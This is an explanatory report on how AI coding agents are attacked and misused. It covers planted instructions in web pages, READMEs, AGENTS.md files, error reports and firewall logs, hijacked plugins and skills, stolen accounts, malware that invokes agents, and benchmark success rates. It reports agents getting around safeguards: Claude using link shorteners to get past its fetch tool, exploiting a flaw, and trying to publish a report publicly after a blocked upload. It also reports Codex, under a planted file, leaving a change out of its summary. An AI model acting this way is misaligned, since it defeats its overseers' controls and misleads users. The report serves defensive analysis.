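Auto mode is therefore a large improvement for someone who would otherwise approve everything. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

The classifier compares an action with the user's messages. This works well when an outsider has misled the agent through a document, but less well when an intruder operates the agent directly, because the intruder can write those messages. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside, are supposed to stay blocked even when the user asks for them, but whoever controls the session may be able to change its permission mode.

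Restrictions that a user states in the conversation can be lost. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything yet, the classifier treats this as a reason to block publication. But the classifier has to find that message in the conversation each time, and the harness may remove older messages to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

### When the agent looks for another way

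When the harness refuses a request in auto mode, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result and continues working. Anthropic adds an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The harness enforces the refusal but not this instruction, which the model may fail to follow. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

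Anthropic reports that an agent used by its own staff failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Nobody had planted instructions or taken over the session. Auto mode blocked the attempt because publishing the report required a new request, which the harness could check.

Other workarounds got further. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

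- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. The report covers tests and internal use, so it does not show how often customers' agents behave this way.

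The shortened links show the weakness of checking the form of a request. A shortened link is a different address for the same page, and it presumably got past a tool that would have refused the original. A limit on which servers the agent's computer may contact would be harder to get around this way, because it applies again when the link redirects to its real destination. But Claude Code's built-in sandbox wouldn't have provided that limit, since its list of permitted addresses doesn't apply to the web-fetching tool. To get it, the owner would have to run the whole agent inside an isolated environment, as Anthropic recommends for unattended work without checks.

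If the agent may use a website, the operating system can't distinguish a harmless form submission from a harmful one, because both are ordinary traffic to a permitted address. Only a person, the model or something like the auto mode classifier can judge what the form means. An isolated environment would protect the owner's files but not the people who receive the form.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This restriction doesn't depend on the model's judgment or the wording of a request. It is practical for a test, but many people install an agent so that it can use the web for them.

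## How can someone other than the owner come to steer the agent?

Permission rules, sandboxes and auto mode's classifier all act on what the agent tries to do, and none of them can establish who wanted it done. An outsider can become the source of the agent's instructions in four ways, each with a different prerequisite.

| Route | What the outsider needs first |
|---|---|
| Material the agent reads | A place to put text that the agent will open during a task |
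| Instruction files, plugins and connectors | A way to get a file into a folder where the agent starts, or control of an add-on the owner uses |
| Remote control | The owner's account, or permission to message the agent |
| A foothold | The ability to run something on the computer |

Planted text steers an agent only if the model follows it, so its success rate varies by model. A stolen account or a malicious plugin can give an attacker control of the agent no matter how well the developers trained the model.

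### Why a model confuses text with instructions

Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed fragments of commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command.

A language model has no such separation. It computes its reply from the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text), and the markers that show which part came from the user are tokens too. Training makes the model tend to respect those markers, but unusual wording can defeat that tendency.

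Perfect labels wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because people ask agents to follow instructions they find. If a user says "set up this project", the agent is supposed to open the README and run its commands. But it should refuse a README line that would send the user's keys to a stranger. Both instructions come from the same file and look like setup steps, so the agent has to judge what the user would want. In tests described in Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026), such hidden instructions made agents send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases.

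Sometimes an agent goes wrong without any planted text. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes agents that followed vendors' own documentation to package names that nobody had registered and anyone could claim. The researchers recorded which programs had started each installation. These included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, observed that the people supervising the agents don't question the documentation either.

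### Material the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection requires an outsider to put text where an agent will read it, and the agent must have access to something worth taking or changing.

*Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Adversa AI, a security company, demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The researchers asked the agent to read a single web page while it was in autopilot mode, in which it carries out steps without stopping for approval. The page contained hidden instructions, disguised so that safety filters would not recognize them. The agent followed them and sent out a file of the kind that holds a project's production passwords. The contents reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

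One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. Copilot can choose the model automatically, and according to Adversa the user then doesn't see which one is running. The same request about the same page could therefore leak passwords in one session but not in another. GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

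That reply applies less well when the harmful text arrives through a tool the company already relies on. In June 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack it calls Agentjacking, which uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Many organizations expose the address to which their software sends these reports, so an outsider can submit a false one. When a developer asks an agent to look into recent errors, the agent reads the outsider's text.

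Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the technique worked in tests with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. By 17 June, Tenet had found 2,388 organizations with exposed addresses, and agents at more than 100 companies had run its test code. The attack therefore works on companies' own systems as well as in a laboratory. Its success rate can't be calculated from these numbers, because an organization where no agent opened the false report looks the same as one where the agent refused to follow it.

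Even a security tool can deliver an attacker's text to an agent. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) describes an attack in which a firewall blocks a malicious request and logs it. If someone later asks an agent to review the blocked traffic, the agent reads the attacker's text in the log. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code in a configuration that the vendor recommends.

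Outsiders also post instructions on websites for any agent that reads them. On 5 December 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that 531 web domains were serving the same file, according to Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file*. The file looks like a guide to making backups, but an agent that followed it would copy a project's whole history to an unknown company's server. Nearly all the sites with a recorded address were at one hosting provider, which suggests a single operator. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent followed the instructions.

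### Instruction files

An instruction file gives an outsider more influence over the agent than a web page does, because the harness loads the file automatically and presents it to the model as guidance for the work. The outsider has to get the file into a folder where the owner starts the agent.

Software from Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for agents, stopped an agent on a customer's machine from installing a package already known to be malicious. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, traces the install instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. AGENTS.md is a standard name for an instruction file, and Codex reads such files when it starts. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes.

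The company argues that the Downloads folder is unusually dangerous because a website can save a file there without a click and choose the file's name. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that check. For the attack to work, the owner must still start an agent in the folder, perhaps to tidy it up. Codex must also trust the folder, which it does once the owner has worked there, according to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026).

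Forever Security then ran the attacker's file, unchanged, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex altered its own settings and installed the package. Codex uses those settings in every folder, so it would run the attacker's command again in later sessions, even on unrelated projects. The change also leaves a trace that an investigator can find. Most later trials used a harmless substitute for the package, and Markovic reports that the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts.

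For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, meant to make the agent send its requests to a server they controlled, which would reveal the user's login token. The attack worked about half the time, even though Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses one that looks wrong. The two products' rates can't be compared directly because the attacks differed. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md since September if the folder has no instruction file in Claude's own format. One planted file can now reach both products, although text that works on one may fail on the other.

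Nobody knows how the file got onto the customer's machine. David (2026) recounts in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever Security built a web page that could plant such a file, and that journalists at BleepingComputer tested it. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they showed a download notification, while Brave asked first. A website could therefore have planted the customer's file, but the file could also have come in an archive the user downloaded or from a malicious program already on the computer. In the last case, the attacker would have had access to the machine before the agent was involved.

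It is also unclear what the package would have done. David notes that the malware campaign it belongs to targets Windows, but the planted instructions relied on a part of macOS. Forever Security blocked the installation before any code ran, so there were no effects to observe on the customer's machine.

The company's figures on how many people are exposed are hard to interpret. It says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, but in its summary for managers, it says that half of the companies it measured had employees running these assistants at all. Both could be true only if nearly every company with such agents had someone using one in Downloads. Both figures also count companies, so they don't show how many people or sessions are at risk.

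An outsider can get in more directly by supplying the project itself. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file in a project labelled as a coding challenge. A code editor reads the file when the user opens the project, and the file was meant to download code from the internet and run it on the user's machine. Security scanners missed it for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, confirmed that it was malicious, and Google linked it to a group it was already tracking. Anyone who starts an agent in such a folder faces the same problem as the owner of the planted AGENTS.md.

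### Plugins and connectors

A plugin is an add-on that can combine instructions, scripts and MCP servers. To attack through one, an outsider must persuade the owner to install it or take control of one already installed. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that Claude Code's plugins run outside any sandbox with all the user's permissions. An instruction in a plugin can call a command, which can run a script, which can contact an MCP server, and the user approves only the installation.

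Careful organizations review one version of a plugin and pin it, which means recording that version's unique identifier so that the agent installs only that one. On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* revealed that the agents requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the place where a plugin's code was stored could therefore supply different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. With automatic updates on, that code would be installed without the owner clicking anything.

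The flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. If the outsider controls the plugin's code and the agent has the flaw, the wrong version installs. The failure doesn't involve the model, so it has no success rate like those for prompt injection.

*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, GitHub Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it. AIR Security sells a protected plugin marketplace, so it benefits from alarm about other marketplaces, but the two fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real.

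Attackers can take control of a plugin's code, as they have with skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task. AIR Security had earlier counted 925 hijacked skills, affecting 134,000 agents. The attackers took over the places where the skills' code was stored, so users didn't have to choose anything suspicious.

A malicious skill can also work by giving the model instructions. Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 such skills in August. The skills succeeded in about 96% of cases on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026).

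Connectors carry an additional risk even when their makers are honest. One that fetches error reports from Sentry can work as intended and still give the agent a report that an outsider wrote. Checking the connector's code wouldn't reveal the problem, because the harmful part is in the data it fetches.

### Remote control and the accounts behind it

Some agents accept messages from a phone, so an owner can give a computer at home a job while travelling. The phone usually can't connect to the computer directly, because routers and firewalls block unexpected incoming connections. Instead, the harness opens an outgoing connection to the maker's server and waits for messages. When the owner types a message in the phone app, the server passes it to the harness, which adds it to the prompt as the user's own words. The agent's replies return the same way. Anthropic used this arrangement for Claude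 Code's Remote Control feature, introduced in February 2026.

The sender's login authenticates the message. The phone and the computer are logged in to the same account, so the server treats a message from one as an instruction for the other, and the computer has no way to check who is holding the phone.

On a chat service, a connector logs in, receives messages sent to the agent and passes them to the harness. The service identifies the account that sent each message, and the connector should check that account against a list of permitted senders. Without such a list, anyone who can message the connector can instruct the agent. If the connector permits a whole group chat, every member can instruct the agent, including people who join later.

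Someone who steals the owner's account can send the agent messages that carry the owner's full authority, so they don't need to trick the model into mistaking a document for a request. Auto mode's classifier would offer less protection because it relies on messages from the owner's account. If the phone app can answer approval prompts, the intruder can also approve the agent's actions.

The intruder also needs the computer to be on, with the harness running and remote control enabled. Deny rules and sandbox limits still apply unless the remote session can change them. The owner may notice unfamiliar messages in the session's history, and the service may record a login from a new device.

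In Forever Security's attack on Claude Code, the planted file exposed a login token, which could give an attacker a second route to steering the agent. The company describes the result as an account takeover. But services can restrict what each token can do, and a stolen token would give remote control of a computer only if the service accepted it for that purpose.

### A foothold already on the machine

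An intruder who can run programs under the owner's account can use the agent without tricking the owner or the model. They can start a session, write messages as the user, plant an instruction file or change the agent's settings. They usually don't need administrator rights, because the agent's files belong to the owner's account.

In October, Heaton described a worm that Unit 42 had found spreading through npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. It had infected more than 400 packages and stolen cloud keys and other secrets from developers' machines. It also changed project and agent settings so that it would run again whenever the developer opened a project or started an AI coding session. Refusal training would not have stopped the worm, because it didn't need the model to follow any instruction.

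NVIDIA tested what a compromised dependency (outside software that a project relies on) could do by planting an AGENTS.md file for Codex. According to daily.dev's account of the test, the file led Codex to ignore the user's request, add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that the risk didn't significantly exceed that of any compromised dependency.

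OpenAI has a point, because malicious code that can write an instruction file can often change the program directly. But a developer may examine an unexplained change more closely than one their own agent made and summarized. Any further advantage of going through the agent depends on what access it gives the intruder and how well it hides the intruder's actions.

### How often planted text works

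Published success rates range from less than one in a thousand to almost every attempt.

| Attack | Agent or model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills (Yang and colleagues, August 2026) | Gemini CLI | 95.5–96.1% |
| Malicious skills (Yang and colleagues, August 2026) | Qwen Code | 71.6–74.0% |
| Planted instruction file (Forever Security, October 2026) | Codex | Over 90% |
| A different instruction file (Forever Security, October 2026) | Claude Code | About 50% |
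| Firewall log (Adversa AI's September 2026 list) | Claude Code | 90% |
| Web page (Adversa AI, October 2026) | Copilot CLI, one model | 50% |
| Indirect injection (Trajectory Labs, July 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Indirect injection (Trajectory Labs, July 2026) | Anthropic's latest models at the time, without checks | 0.09% |

Differences between the models explain only part of this range. Trajectory Labs made hundreds of attempts against each model and reported the average, while Forever Security and Adversa each reported on a particular attack it had found or built. Security companies have little reason to publish attacks that fail, so these two companies' figures measure how reliable a successful attack can be, not how likely a new one is to succeed. Instruction files and skills also have an advantage as routes of attack, because the agent is supposed to follow them.

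The low average for Anthropic's models is compatible with the 90% rate for the firewall log, because a model can resist almost every attack in a set of tests and still be vulnerable to one outside it. The average is more useful for comparing models, while the high rates better indicate what a determined attacker might achieve after finding an attack that works. Either result could change when the maker updates the model.

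Even a low rate adds up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a chance of $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. At a 0.09% success rate, that chance falls to about 9%, and the attacker would need roughly 770 attempts to have an even chance.

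Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next, which is often false. Suppose one planted text in 50 works half the time and the rest never work, so the average success rate is still 1%. An attacker who picks one text at random and tries it 100 times has only about a 2% chance of success, because 49 of the 50 texts never work. With a 1% average, 63% is the maximum chance of success for 100 attempts with one randomly chosen text against the same system. The defender may also notice the early attempts and block the later ones.

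Attackers who learn from failed attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. They can test many texts on their own copy of the agent, discard the ones that fail and improve the ones that nearly work. By the time they use a text on someone else, its success rate may be far above the average. Many owners' agents also use the same model, so a text that works on one agent is likely to work on others and can affect many people at once.

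Success also means different things in these tests. In Adversa's test, a file left the machine, while in most of Forever Security's trials, the agent ran a harmless program. On a real computer, a sandbox or deny rule might still stop a harmful action that the model attempts. None of the rates accounts for how often an ordinary user's agent encounters planted text, which an owner would need to know to estimate the risk over a year.

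### What counts as a vulnerability

The makers treat some of these attacks as faults in their products and others as a consequence of how people use them. When a maker accepts that its product is at fault, it usually fixes the vulnerability, which often also gets an entry in a public catalogue that companies use to decide what to update. If the maker doesn't accept this, an organization may never hear of the problem through its normal process.

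Under GitHub's bug bounty rules, a report of prompt injection qualifies only if it demonstrates a concrete security effect, such as exposing data from another project or acting without the confirmation that the product requires. In Adversa's test, the user had chosen a mode that requires no confirmation, which supports GitHub's decision. But the rules also mention bypassing safety controls, and Adversa had disguised its instructions to get past safety filters. GitHub had also dismissed an earlier report about Copilot CLI from the security company PromptArmor as a known issue without significant risk.

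When Phoenix Security reported that a Claude Code feature for supplying login details could run commands, Anthropic replied that this was by design and compared the feature to an equivalent one in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Phoenix Security thought the comparison strengthened its case.

The makers do respond when their own software or default settings fail. Besides the Plugin4Shell fixes, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released mitigations for flaws that researchers presented in August, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. The flaws affected automated workflows that use the companies' coding agents. Adversa AI says that a single message from a stranger was enough to run code through configurations the companies had published. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which material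 Gemini CLI trusts when no person is present.

This suggests a rough dividing line. If the software doesn't do what it is supposed to, such as install only the reviewed version of a plugin, the maker fixes it. If the software works as designed but the model acts on text it should have ignored, the maker is more likely to hold the user responsible. The distinction helps determine who can write a patch, since nobody can correct a model's judgment as precisely as they can add a missing check. It is a less fair way to assign responsibility, because people install agents to read web pages, error reports and other people's code, and a Copilot user with automatic model selection can't see which model will judge that text.

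OpenAI and Anthropic could make this attack harder, although Forever Security says there is nothing for them to patch because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. Operating systems already mark many downloaded files as coming from the internet. A harness could check for that mark before loading an instruction file, or refuse to treat the Downloads folder as a trusted project. Neither change would require the model to recognize a malicious sentence.

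## What does an intruder gain from an agent that is already there?

An intruder with a foothold on a computer can often open the same files as the agent, so the agent is useful to them only if it saves them work, reaches something their own program can't, or makes their activity harder to notice. Hand bases the argument for using the agent mainly on saved work.

### The cost of learning an unfamiliar machine

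According to Hand, an installed agent makes few new actions possible, but it reduces how much an intruder has to learn about a machine before they can do anything useful with it. The agent runs the same commands and opens the same files as an intruder working manually, so a defender who monitors a file of cloud keys will see the access in both cases.

Suppose an intruder gets into a support engineer's laptop and wants the customer database, but doesn't know what the company calls it, which server it runs on or how staff log in. Without an agent, they would have to list folders, read notes and scripts, and guess which of many internal names matters. This takes time and experience, and Hand argues that this step has traditionally slowed intrusions. An agent can read the same notes and scripts and answer questions about them in plain language. It also starts with general knowledge, such as where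 common programs store login details and how companies usually set up the systems that build and release software.

An agent can give an intruder only the information it can read, which leaves out things a long-serving employee knows but nobody wrote down, such as which server the company stopped using last year. Hand's claim that an attacker with an agent can work with the context and speed of such an employee therefore goes too far. Hand built a toolkit to demonstrate the idea but did not measure how much time an intruder saves.

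An intruder could also get much of the same saving without the victim's agent. Any capable model can identify where programs usually store credentials, so the intruder could give their own model a list of the machine's folders and ask where to look. The installed agent's advantage is what is specific to its owner: past conversations, connections to company systems and permissions the owner has granted.

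An intruder can find the most common secrets without a model, because many programs keep login details in standard places that a short script can check in seconds. An agent is more useful when text has to be understood before its value is clear, as with a password mentioned in meeting notes.

For an intruder, using the owner's agent has drawbacks that a script avoids. Deny rules or a sandbox may block it, the model may refuse, and the requests normally go to the maker's servers, where the maker may notice misuse. An intruder who controls the account can change some of the agent's settings, but not the model's training.

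Unit 42 supports Hand's concession about traces. It collected 405 malware samples in which AI was a working part, a feature of the delivery or just branding, and said that AI changes how code is written, not how it runs. This fits malware written with AI help, but is less accurate for malware that gets instructions from a model while running, because part of its behaviour then depends on the model's output.

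### When the agent can reach more

On a Mac, the intruder's program and the agent can run under the same account but have different access. The macOS privacy system, TCC, may keep the intruder's program out of the owner's Documents folder and mail, while the agent has Full Disk Access. An intruder who can give the agent instructions can then get files that their own program can't open. But if the intruder's program starts a new copy of the agent, macOS may treat that program as the responsible process, in which case the copy gets only the access granted to the program.

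An agent's connections to other systems can matter more to an intruder than the files it can reach. Through its MCP servers, an agent may be able to search the owner's email, read the company's support tickets or query a database. Hand regards an agent connected to an internal ticketing system as a fundamentally different opportunity from one that can reach only local files. Going through the agent may be the only way to use such a connection if the login details are encrypted or the service accepts requests only from the agent. If the details are readable on the disk, the intruder may be able to take them and use the service directly, in which case using the agent only saves work.

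The intruder's program can also have less access than the owner's account, for example when it runs inside a sandboxed application. An agent outside the sandbox could reach much more, but the intruder first needs a way to pass it instructions.

An agent becomes more useful to an intruder as its access widens. Hand expects owners to keep widening this access, because an agent is also more useful to them when it can see more files, control more applications and reach more company systems.

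### What agents leave on disk

Agents store a good deal about their owners' work, and an intruder can often read it without running the agent. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026), published on 12 August by the security company SpecterOps, examines what four products leave on a computer: Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and the command-line version of Google's Antigravity.

| Kind of data | What it may contain | What an intruder may gain |
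|---|---|---|
| Login tokens | Proof that the owner has logged in, email addresses, company account identifiers | Use of the owner's agent account, sometimes after the first token expires |
| Settings and permission rules | Trusted projects, sandbox limits, actions that need no approval, sometimes keys | Knowledge of what the agent can do without asking |
| Conversation histories | Requests, server names, commands, error messages, sometimes passwords | An explanation of the owner's work and the systems behind it |
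| Session and project records | Titles, dates, recent files, plans | Knowledge of which projects are active |
| Connector lists | Connected services and how the agent logs in to them | Knowledge of which company systems the agent can reach |

Login tokens are the most directly useful data to steal, but Kramer mainly argues that the other data is valuable even when it contains no passwords. For example, if a developer asks an agent why a software release failed, the conversation may include the server's name, an explanation of how releases work and the commands the agent ran. Without an agent, the same information would be scattered across a terminal, a code editor and several other programs, and much of the explanation might not be written down.

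An intruder can read such a conversation to choose a target before doing anything riskier, such as collecting credentials or operating the agent. This is a stronger form of Hand's argument about context. The owner has already explained the work to the agent, and the intruder can read that explanation without using a model, so model refusals offer no protection.

Kramer tested the tools on their own devices and doesn't report how much sensitive material other people's histories contain. Kramer also warns that the tool's built-in search for passwords may produce many false positives. The exposure probably varies a lot between someone who uses an agent daily on company systems and someone who occasionally uses one to sort holiday photos.

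Hand showed that an intruder who can alter a saved conversation may also influence the agent when the owner resumes that conversation. The owner may not see the added text on screen, but it remains in the stored record, where an investigator can find it.

Kramer points out that security teams already watch browser data and terminal histories closely, and recommends treating agent data with the same care. Kramer suggests first listing which machines hold this data and who can read it. The security team can build the list from file sizes, dates and permissions, without reading employees' conversations. The organization can then tighten access or delete old conversations sooner, although deletion also removes records that an investigation might need.

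Detecting that someone has read the data is harder. On Windows, administrators first have to turn on auditing for the relevant files. Standard file monitoring on macOS reports changes but doesn't confirm reads. On Linux, monitoring reads can produce so many events that it needs careful tuning. Some AI companies give business customers logs of account activity that an intruder on the laptop can't erase, but these logs wouldn't show someone copying an old conversation from the disk.

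### The attack on Nx users

In August 2025, malware tried to use the AI tools it found on hundreds of developers' machines, and the results became public. Developers install Nx, a tool for building software, about 6 million times a week, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account. The attackers found that an automated check on Nx's project could run text from the title of a proposed code change as a command. They exploited this flaw to steal the token Nx used to publish its packages on npm.

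According to Nx's official advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, the attackers published eight malicious versions of the main package between 6:32 and 8:37 p.m. US Eastern time, and npm had removed them by 10:44 p.m. Two related packages stayed available until the next morning. The Nx team had already removed the faulty check from its main branch, but it believes the attackers used an older branch that still contained it.

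*s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, describes malware that ran as soon as someone installed the package containing it, except on Windows, where it stopped immediately. Ordinary code collected GitHub and npm tokens and the environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit and that often include keys. The malware also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran any it found with approval prompts turned off and asked them to list files that might hold secrets. It then uploaded what it had gathered to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

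Some victims had never installed the package themselves. An Nx extension for Visual Studio Code downloaded and ran the malicious version when it checked which version of Nx was current.

Two companies analyzed the leaked data, using different samples of roughly a thousand cases each. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that about half of the victims had at least one of the three AI tools, most often Claude. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) reports 33%, and neither company explains the difference.

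The AI search usually failed. GitGuardian found 366 machines on which the malware had tried to use an AI tool, but the tool wrote the list of files on only 95 of them (26%). GitGuardian suspects that many of the tools refused, and some of the replies declined to help collect credentials. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini rejected a smaller share.

Other failures were unrelated to the model's judgment. Some accounts had run out of credit, some logins didn't work, and some copies of Claude Code still needed the owner's consent before they could run without approval prompts. Gemini was restricted to the project folder by default, which stopped almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's folder, and the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files.

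According to Wiz, the AI step took data in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files it took contained fewer than 100 different valid secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, although the first version of the request included wallet files.

The ordinary code did far more damage. Every victim whose data appeared on GitHub had lost at least a GitHub token, and almost 90% of those tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories holding the data. The attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these formerly private repositories and found 11,168 valid secrets in them, while Wiz counted more than 6,700.

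These results are evidence against the idea that malware can easily take over whatever agent it finds. They are a weaker test of Hand's argument, which concerns an intruder who asks questions, reads the answers and follows up. The Nx malware sent one fixed request, so it could not correct a search that started in the wrong folder. It also requested only a list of files, which a script could have produced, and didn't use the owner's past conversations or connections.

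Kurmi describes the attack as the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools in this way. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* groups it with three other cases from around the same time, including LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025. In these cases, the malware carried prompts for a model and ran the model's output on the victim's machine.

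### An attacker who brought the agent

An intruder can get much of what Hand describes without using an agent that is already on the computer. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) reports an intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. Clark concludes that an AI agent under the attacker's control chose the commands after the break-in.

The attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a program for running Python code in a web browser, on a machine that anyone could reach online. Thirty seconds after first connecting, they began searching for credentials and found two for Amazon's cloud. They used these to fetch an SSH key from the victim's online store of secrets, then used the key to log in to a gateway server to the internal network, where a password file gave them access to a database. In 113 seconds on the gateway, they opened eight sessions and copied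 the database's structure and contents.

Clark says the whole attack took less than an hour, but the timeline in the same article covers about 69 minutes. Nothing visible happened for 48 of those minutes, between when the attacker left the marimo machine and when the attacker first used the stolen cloud credentials.

Sysdig could see the commands but not the program that sent them, so Clark had to infer that an agent was involved. The main signs were:

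- The attacker asked for database tables by name, although nothing on the gateway identified the application that used the database.
- A note in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands, which arrived quickly from six network addresses.
- The commands limited and divided their output in ways that suit a program reading it.
- Later commands reused details that earlier ones had uncovered, such as the database password.

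The table names are weaker evidence than Clark suggests, because the attacker had requested a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and could have taken the names from it. A person could have written the note into a script in advance, and Clark accepts that a well-made script could show any one of the output habits. Together, these signs still make an agent the most likely explanation, especially since the attacker moved so quickly through an unfamiliar system.

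Clark argues that agents make attacks cheaper rather than giving attackers new capabilities, which is close to Hand's view. An attacker with a conventional script has to spend time adapting it to each new target. An agent can respond to a missing file or an unexpected database by itself, so the attacker mainly pays for the model's running time. In a harmless example of the same saving, Kramer used Codex to build tools for three operating systems in under four weeks, despite having little experience of developing for them.

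Attackers who bring their own agent avoid most of the problems that stopped the Nx malware. They know the agent works, they can choose its model and settings, and the owner's permission rules don't apply to it. They give up the owner's privacy grants, connections and past conversations, unless they can copy or reach those separately. They also have to run an unfamiliar program on the machine or, as in the Sysdig case, control it from outside, and a defender may notice either.

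Refusals can still hinder intruders. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) found that attackers were increasingly interested in models they could run themselves, without a company's restrictions. But those models still performed worse at the time, and commercial ones remained more productive even for people with openly malicious aims. The incentive to use a commercial model weakens as the alternatives improve.

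### How often agents do what an attacker asks

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Harness is Not Secure*, built a benchmark called AdvCLI to measure how often agents refuse harmful requests and how often they complete them. The latest version includes models from 2026. Its 140 tasks come in three kinds:

- 40 direct requests, which state a harmful goal.
- 74 technique-based requests, which also describe a method from MITRE ATT&CK.
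- 26 full attack chains, which combine several stages, such as gaining administrator rights and then moving to another machine.

The agents worked on a simulated company network of three Linux machines: an employee's workstation, an administration server and a web server. All the data was artificial, and the researchers reset the network after every task. They tested seven agents with nine models, in 14 combinations.

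AdvCLI uses fixed checks to decide whether an attack succeeded, while many benchmarks use another model as the judge. If the task was to remove a file, for example, a command run in a separate session checks whether the file is gone. If the task was to install something that acts later, the check creates the conditions that should trigger it and tests whether the effect occurs.

The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded for a selection of combinations. The share that the agent started is in brackets.

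| Agent and model | Direct requests | Technique-based requests | Full chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35% (50%) | 51% (70%) | 4% (15%) |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% (80%) | 62% (85%) | 58% (88%) |
| OpenAI Agent SDK, GPT-5.4 | 15% (30%) | 31% (49%) | 12% (15%) |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% (8%) | 24% (53%) | 31% (35%) |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% (33%) | 22% (47%) | 15% (23%) |
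| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% (15%) | 39% (57%) | 4% (8%) |
| Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.1 | 15% (28%) | 62% (86%) | 23% (54%) |
| Cursor IDE, Claude Opus 4.1 | 23% (33%) | 39% (57%) | 27% (31%) |
| Average of all 14 combinations | 24% (44%) | 46% (72%) | 19% (40%) |

An agent counts as having started if it used at least one tool. This includes agents that looked around and then refused, so the true refusal rate is somewhat higher than the table implies.

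Agents succeeded almost twice as often when the attacker described a method, but most of that difference comes from how often they started the task. They completed about 55% of the direct requests they started and 65% of the technique-based ones. Once an agent was willing to act, it could often find a method by itself, which is the kind of knowledge it is supposed to save the attacker from needing. The averages therefore count against Hand less than they first appear to. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks don't match one for one.

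Luo and colleagues suggest that a request looks more like normal work when it describes the method, since many of the steps also occur in administration, debugging or security testing. This may also explain why agents did best at credential access, with an average success rate of 57%, compared with 30% for exfiltration. An intruder who uses the agent only to find credentials, and moves the data out by other means, would be giving it the task it is most likely to carry out.

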